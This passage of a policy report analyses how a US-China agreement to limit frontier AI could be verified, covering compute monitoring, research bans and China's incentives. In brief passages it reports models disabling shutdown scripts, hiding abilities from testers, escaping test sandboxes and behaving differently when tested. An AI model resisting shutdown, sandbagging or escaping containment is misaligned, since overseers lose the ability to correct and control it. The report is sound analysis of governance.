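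Reports from the chips themselves could provide much more detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes hardware that issues a receipt for each job. A developer could show that it had trained nothing above a cap by producing receipts that together account for the full capacity of its data centres. Some leading chips already support part of this through "confidential computing", which lets a program use private data while revealing only the result.

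Both governments would have to trust the chip, which is difficult because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to believe that a reporting feature in an Nvidia chip was not also being used to spy, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's chips. Even if they agreed on a new design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total.

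Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this problem, because engineers from both countries could build them together using older and simpler technology. A network tap, for example, records data passing between chips or in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would capture all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, but the design is still only a schematic. Harack and colleagues think some devices of this kind could be ready after several months of concentrated work, though installing them everywhere would take longer.

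### Recomputing samples of declared work

Inspectors can test an operator's account of its work by repeating part of it. The operator first hands over cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix the code, data and intermediate results without revealing them. Inspectors then choose samples of the work, obtain the material for them and rerun them on a computer both sides trust. If the results match, that part of the account was accurate.

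Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the declared work. If 1 percent of the work is false, 300 randomly chosen samples have a 95 percent chance of including some of the false part, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Repeating the work exactly is difficult, however, because large training systems can produce slightly different numbers each time. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method that compares gradients, which training uses to adjust a model, and accepts small differences. Mathematical proofs that the work was done correctly would be stronger evidence, but they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

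Recomputation catches only false statements about declared work. To find work that the operator left out, inspectors have to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. If inspectors can account for a data centre with 100,000 chips to within 2 percent, the margin of error equals the output of 2,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is well below a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but six times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

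Engineers have started to build these systems, but on a scale far below the hundreds of thousands of chips that a full system would cover. In the summer of 2026, Amodo said in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot that combined recomputation with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo sells hardware engineering and has an interest in the idea's success. Amodo also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

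### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a secret project can reveal it without any new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three are on-chip features, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around these technical layers until much more research is done, whereas the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

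It is less clear how well those layers would work. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 200 members would then have an 87 percent chance of being exposed within the year, and one with 20 members an 18 percent chance. Real people's decisions depend on one another's and on how much they fear their government, so these figures only show why large projects are harder to keep secret.

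Rewards and protection could make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview a facility's staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, but interviews depend on noticing when somebody lies. Scientists have not established that polygraphs can detect lies reliably.

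### Can governments verify a ban on research?

The draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check whether people were obeying the research restrictions. Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, does not settle exactly which research would be forbidden and is uncertain how easy the checks would be.

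Research can leave far fewer traces than training. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers made around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Both figures are below the draft treaty's monitoring thresholds, so its chip rules would have missed that half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

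Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which helps inspectors. It also helps that few people have the necessary skills. Scher's overall estimate is tens of thousands worldwide, few enough that a treaty organisation could realistically keep track of them.

He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who may act out of conviction. He lists 28 mechanisms and sorts them by target.

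| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, international search warrants, sting operations | Small projects leave little evidence |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Organisations that nobody has identified |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of how people use AI models | Hidden chips |
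| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better company security, limits on publishing model weights | Prevents some violations but doesn't detect them |

Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, would give other countries some reassurance but are not verification in the strict sense.

For known companies, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code, experiment records and research documents and report only what might break the rules, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Another system could look for forbidden research in what people ask AI models to do. Inspectors would have to be sure that the systems had access to everything and had not been tricked or sabotaged. Full-time human auditors would be a simpler addition. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

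Scher also proposes that inspectors review training on monitored chips to look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better method with a handful of chips, but it would want a large cluster to take full advantage of it. By reviewing the training code on every large cluster, inspectors could notice a method nobody has published. This is probably the most valuable idea in the paper, because inspectors don't have to find the original experiment. The review fails if the group has a large hidden cluster of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

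Some verification mechanisms are closer to ready than others. Governments could quickly set up whistleblower channels, interviews and intelligence gathering. They could also require several employees from different parts of a company to sign statements that it was doing no forbidden research, though these would be of little use against a competent violator. Monitoring what chips are doing needs much more development. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a legal model for international searches. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever used that right, so there is no evidence of what would happen if one demanded to see a suspected secret laboratory.

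A research ban could be useful without being perfectly enforced. Scher guesses, informally, that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead of one. Progress would probably slow less than this, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. A rival government would also find the overall cut less reassuring, since one country's secret programme might account for much of the remaining effort.

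AI systems that can do research by themselves would make secret projects harder to detect. A secret project today needs experts as well as chips, and those experts could reveal it. Once AI can do the experts' work, the project needs only chips and a capable model, so whistleblowers and interviews become less useful. Governments could partly make up for this by monitoring AI systems closely, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher warns that many of these powers could be used for political repression or to stop legitimate research.

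### Testing the finished model

Under a testing standard, cryptographic commitments could prove that the model a country tested has the same weights as the one its companies use. Confidential computing could let one government test another's model while keeping both the tests and the model secret from the other side, perhaps in a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded. Harack and colleagues think such a centre is possible but list it among the projects that still need a realistic plan.

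Even an honest test can show only that a model has a dangerous ability; it cannot reliably establish the most the model can do. Scher points out that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. Baker and colleagues add that governments could verify a score perfectly and still have chosen the wrong test. Countries could therefore confirm that everyone had followed a testing agreement without knowing whether the models were safe.

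### What carries over from arms control

An AI agreement could copy nuclear and chemical inspections, in which inspectors check a country's declarations on site and use intelligence to look for omissions. Treaties from SALT I to New START also allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and prohibited interference with them. Like nuclear material, AI chips are scarce, expensive physical objects whose production governments can track.

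Other features of arms control apply less well to AI. A treaty can ban a type of missile outright, so inspectors who find one have found a violation. But most uses of an AI chip would remain legal, and its owner can switch between uses in minutes. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

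Governments would also have less time to respond to a violation than under a nuclear agreement. In nuclear inspections, "breakout time" is roughly how long a country would need to make a bomb once it decided to. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb at about a year. A known data centre with 300,000 chips like the one in the example could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. A government that expelled the inspectors might finish a forbidden run of that size before other governments agreed on a response. Inspectors would therefore have to be present continuously, and it would be safer to switch off chips not needed for permitted work.

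Biological weapons are the closest precedent for a ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because defensive and offensive work look similar and inspections might expose companies' trade secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted this lack of verification partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. By contrast, countries spent decades solving the problem of verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments that expect AI to determine which country is strongest will probably want checks more like those for chemical weapons, even though AI research is as hard to inspect as biological research.

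### What could be checked, and when

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in training methods and efficient training across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten sound less hopeful because they focus on finding undeclared sites. The two views are compatible, since good equipment at declared data centres doesn't help inspectors find others.

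| Agreement | Today | After years of work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science and jointly funded projects | Yes | Yes | Misuse of shared knowledge |
| Incident warnings | Only the warnings that governments send | Little better | A government can stay silent |
| Register of new AI chips | Mostly | Yes | Chips already sold |
| Shutdown of known large data centres | Yes | Yes | The cost of idle chips |
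| Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or more | Partly | Probably, if governments keep adjusting it | Smaller sites become sufficient |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | No | At known sites | Hidden sites with a few hundred chips |
| Testing standards | By a country's own inspectors | Probably between rivals | Models that behave differently in tests |
| Waiting period before a model helps with AI research | By embedded evaluators | Possibly between rivals | Telling forbidden research from other work |
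| Ban on some AI research | Partly, at known organisations | Better, at known organisations | Small secret projects |
| Limits on AI weapons | Very little | A little | Military secrecy |

The ratings in the weapons row come from Harack and colleagues. Most of the others are judgements from the evidence above, and they assume that governments cooperate. The waiting period that Amodei wants is harder to verify abroad than a cap on compute, because inspectors would have to know what a company was using its model for. At home, an embedded evaluator could read the company's records and talk to its staff. The understanding that Bessent described between Trump and Xi on military AI belongs in the last row, since neither country is likely to let the other examine its weapons software. The dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington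 and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out, and count as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

Some things may never be verifiable. Inspectors could not rule out a small group somewhere working on better training methods with a few chips, and better sensors would do little to change that. Still, more could become verifiable if governments paid for the work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, European and Chinese researchers published on 24 November, presents verification as a way to expand cooperation between the two countries on risks that cross borders.

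How much undetected cheating a country can tolerate depends on the agreement's purpose. An agreement to slow the frontier mainly has to stop a rival from secretly matching the largest training runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 320,000 chips for 90 days, and satellites, chip records and resident inspectors would have a good chance of detecting it. A permanent ban on superintelligence has to stop every dangerous project for decades, including those that better methods will eventually make possible with a few hundred chips. Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that stopping most of these projects is safer than having no ban, though some might still go undetected.

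## Would China agree to limits and keep them?

China's government insists that AI must stay under human control and is writing rules for that purpose, but it has not publicly offered to slow development. Americans who want a limit have to use China's statements, domestic rules and record to judge how it would respond to a proposal, and they reach opposite conclusions.

### The government's position

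Chinese diplomacy on AI starts from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023. The initiative holds that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. An agreement that froze countries' current ranking in AI would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

In July 2026 China also got the international body it had been proposing for a year. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and 26 other countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Hürriyet Daily News, *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI*, 2026). The next day Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security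 concept", an apparent reference to American chip controls. His specific promises were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI in several regions, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. So far the organisation looks better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it.

The Chinese government's reaction to Amodei's first essay on pacing was less clear than the headlines suggested. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the question he was answering also mentioned the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, so he may have been rejecting that claim more than the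 slowdown.

A day later Guo answered another question about the same appeals and sounded more receptive. He said AI was developing so fast that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no country or company could solve the problem alone. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that he named the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. He neither endorsed a slowdown nor ruled out negotiating one.

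### State media and scholars

State newspapers were much more hostile than the ministry. China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, accused Amodei of a hidden agenda to choke China's AI first, by cutting off chips, cracking down on distillation and guarding model weights, and to negotiate a slowdown only after the gap had widened (ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026)). The editorials show what the party is willing to see published, but they do not commit the government to anything.

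Global Times describes the measures accurately, since Amodei openly wants tighter chip controls alongside pacing. It has less evidence that his motive is American dominance, because he also wants American companies to slow down, which fits poorly with that aim.

Chinese scholars' views are harder to judge, because the state press chooses which scholars to quote. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's remarks about China "hostile" and "groundless". Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. But Mint reports that Chinese industry leaders have generally not called for slower development.

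### China's rules at home

China's cyberspace regulator has overseen three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 edition described a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle.

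The latest edition, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), raises concerns close to Amodei's. It says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and might develop at a speed and in a direction that humans cannot foresee or control. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks, but it describes innovation as the first priority and lists export controls among the threats to the AI supply chain.

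The framework is non-binding guidance. China has more specific rules for AI agents. In May three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. China relies on security assessments, state standards and outside testing, and has not proposed embedded evaluators.

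These are all safety standards, and a government that imposes them at home could probably accept similar ones in an agreement. But none of them caps or delays development, so they don't show whether Beijing would hold its companies back.

### Why China might want a limit

China has reason to agree to limits because, if development continues at full speed, the first superintelligence will probably be American. Beijing has no authority over the companies building it, and an agreement is one of the few ways it could restrain them. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. If Chinese leaders also believe that nobody can yet control a much more capable system, a limit would protect them from mistakes by Chinese companies as well as American ones.

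China has accepted a limit before while it was behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. It has announced no test since, although American officials have accused it of small secret ones, which it denies. But China finished a series of tests shortly before signing and may have already learned what it most needed from testing, which weakens the precedent.

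### Why China might use a limit to catch up

If governments capped training at today's frontier, American companies would have to stop there while Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached the cap. China could therefore erase the American lead without breaking the agreement. It would also gain time to improve its own chips, and the two countries would start level when the limit ended.

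China could get further by cheating than the United States could, because a one-party state can hide a project behind secrecy laws and its citizens have fewer newspapers and courts they can use to expose it. An American company that broke the same agreement would be more likely to face leaks and lawsuits.

Some of China's past conduct also supports the suspicious view. In 2020 China refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear arms, saying its own arsenal was far smaller, and it has expanded that arsenal since. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, though the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The 2015 agreement had no inspections, so its history is a reason to distrust Chinese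 promises that nobody can check. It doesn't show how China would behave under a limit with inspectors and penalties.

### The same suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. Bessent has warned that nothing else will matter if China takes the lead, and Trump also treats the race as decisive. A Chinese planner who takes them at their word would expect Washington to sign a limit only if it kept America ahead, and to leave once it no longer did. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal would support that expectation.

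The planner would also ask who would make American companies comply, since no federal safety law yet binds them. American military laboratories might continue their work in secret, just as Americans fear Chinese ones would. Each government would want proof that the other was keeping to the limits, and neither has yet shown what proof it would give.

### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead depends on the measure. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so comparing the countries also roughly compares open models with closed ones.

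| Measure | Estimate of China's position | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, leading models | 4 to 8 months behind | AI Futures Project, July 2026 |
| General capability, average since 2023 | 7 months behind, with gaps from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| AI as a whole | About a year behind | Trump, November 2026 |
| Cyber and software tasks | Best American model tested solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best | CAISI, September 2025 |
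| Chips | "Probably many years behind" | Bessent, November 2026 |

The figures for capability agree fairly well. The cyber comparison is over a year old and covers one Chinese company, so it is a poor guide to the present gap. More recent evidence is anecdotal. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, escaped a British test sandbox, four months after the earliest of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed. Chinese models can therefore escape too, but an escape depends on the quality of the sandbox as well as the skill of the model. Hugging Face used another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate July's attack because the more restricted American models were less useful for the work. For defenders, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the gap in test scores.

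Bessent's estimate for chips is the largest and the least precise. He had just helped to tighten chip controls, and he based the estimate partly on how few orders China had placed for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy with a licence. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the Chinese are trying to "build out their own chip stack", so the small number of orders may reflect a decision to do without American chips. The analyst Poe Zhao, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, also sees a clear American lead in advanced chips and computing infrastructure. China can make up some of the difference by linking more of its weaker chips, but this uses more electricity.

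A lead of several months strengthens the case for an agreement because, unless China stops too, it is too short for the long pause that Lifland and the supporters of a ban want. It also strengthens the case against one, because a short lead makes cheating more dangerous. Suppose America is six months ahead and stands still while China secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors take two months to notice, a third of the lead is gone, and after six months all of it is. If the lead were three years, six months of cheating would use up only a sixth of it.

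China's incentives also depend on how far it trails America. When it is far behind, it has little hope of winning and more reason to want a limit, but America has less reason to offer one. When it is close, America needs an agreement more, but China may think it can win without one.

### What export controls do to the chances of a deal

The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could often rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. Under the rule of 16 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that would give a company based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, more than a set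 amount of computing power. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence in most cases to send chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100s. If each performs 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, as in the earlier example, 750 of them can train a model with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than 0.25% of the compute needed to train a leading model. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for research, but the operator would need a licence to rent it enough at any one site to train a frontier model.

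In Amodei's view, the controls protect the lead that would let the United States slow down. The new rule also adds to the groundwork for verification by requiring suppliers to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers. Washington could also offer to relax the controls if China agreed to a limit. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the administration could approve more of them without rewriting the rule.

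China's government sees the controls as an attack. Its commerce ministry said the new rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The trade truce between the countries expires in January, which gives Beijing an early opportunity to retaliate. Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributes the rule to American domestic politics and rivalry between departments (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Department's announcement partly supports him, since it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Other Chinese experts in the same article say the rule will not stop China's progress in AI, though the threat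 of countermeasures suggests that Beijing expects the rule to do some harm.

The controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. When a Chinese company trains its models on rented chips in Malaysia, a foreign operator can observe some of what it does. If the company moves the work to Chinese-made chips at home, outsiders will see less. The longer the controls last, the more of China's computing power will come from factories whose output only China can count.

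Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety when he met Trump, despite the rule. But a limit would require much more of China than talks do. Beijing is unlikely to accept a cap on its models while Washington keeps tightening restrictions on its chips, unless it fears the technology more than it resents the controls.

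### A worked example of the race

A simple game shows how much trust a limit requires. Two governments each choose whether to limit AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs for one government, and higher is better.

| | Rival limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government limits | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival limits. The expected payoffs are

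limiting: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Limiting is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p*, the chance that the rival keeps the agreement, is above two-thirds. A government that puts that chance at 60 percent should race, even though both governments would be better off if both limited.

A government needs less trust in its rival if inspectors can detect cheating early. Suppose they catch a cheating rival soon enough for the government to resume development before it has fallen far behind. Limiting while the rival races is then worth 1 instead of 0. The expected value of limiting becomes 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival also limits, and limiting beats racing when *p* exceeds one-half.

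Now suppose racing against a limiter is worth 5, more than the 4 from mutual restraint. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Limiting is worth 4*p*, so it would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain that its rival would limit should race. Early detection doesn't help, because limiting would then be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always less than 2 + 3*p*.

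Only a penalty for racing while the other side limits itself can change that choice. The penalty must be greater than 1 to bring the reward for cheating from 5 to below 4. A penalty of 2 lowers the reward to 3, which restores the original game and its two-thirds requirement. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty must be 4 to have the same average effect.

| Belief about AI | Payoffs | Trust needed to limit |
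|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled race endangers even the winner, but falling behind is worse | As in the first table | More than two-thirds |
| The same, and inspectors would catch cheating early | Limiting against a racer pays 1 | More than one-half |
| The danger is small or manageable, and the winner gains lasting power | Racing against a limiter pays 5 | No amount is enough without a penalty |
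| Any race ends in disaster for everyone | Every outcome except mutual limits pays 0 | Any chance at all |

The last row is close to Irving's view that a company should stop whatever its rivals do. Trump's remarks fit the belief that racing against a limiter has a payoff of 5, since he considers the danger exaggerated and the prize enormous. Xi's calls for human control fit any row. The Chinese framework calls loss of control a serious danger but also puts innovation first, so it doesn't show which game China's leaders think they are playing.

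Being behind changes China's payoffs in two ways. First, China will probably lose if both countries race, so that outcome may be worth 1 to it instead of 2. With the other payoffs as in the first table, China would then need only a one-half chance that America would limit to make limiting worthwhile. Second, China might overtake America if it races while America limits. If overtaking is worth 5 and *p* is the chance that America limits, China's expected payoff is 1 + 4*p* from racing and 4*p* from limiting, so it should race however much it trusts America. The hopeful and suspicious views of China can therefore both be based on its being behind. They differ on whether its leaders would value overtaking America more than they would fear the technology that let them do it.

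The two governments may also rank the possible outcomes differently. If Washington came to fear an uncontrolled race while Beijing still preferred winning to mutual restraint, Washington should expect Beijing to race and would have to race too. Both governments therefore need to be persuaded of the danger, so even a non-binding scientific assessment has some value if both accept it.

If persuasion fails, deterring China from breaking a limit requires a penalty it does not already suffer, so chip controls that are already in full force cannot deter it. If Washington relaxed some of them when a verified limit took effect, it could threaten to restore those controls. But China would have used the chips in the meantime, and the threat would weaken as China became able to make more of its own.
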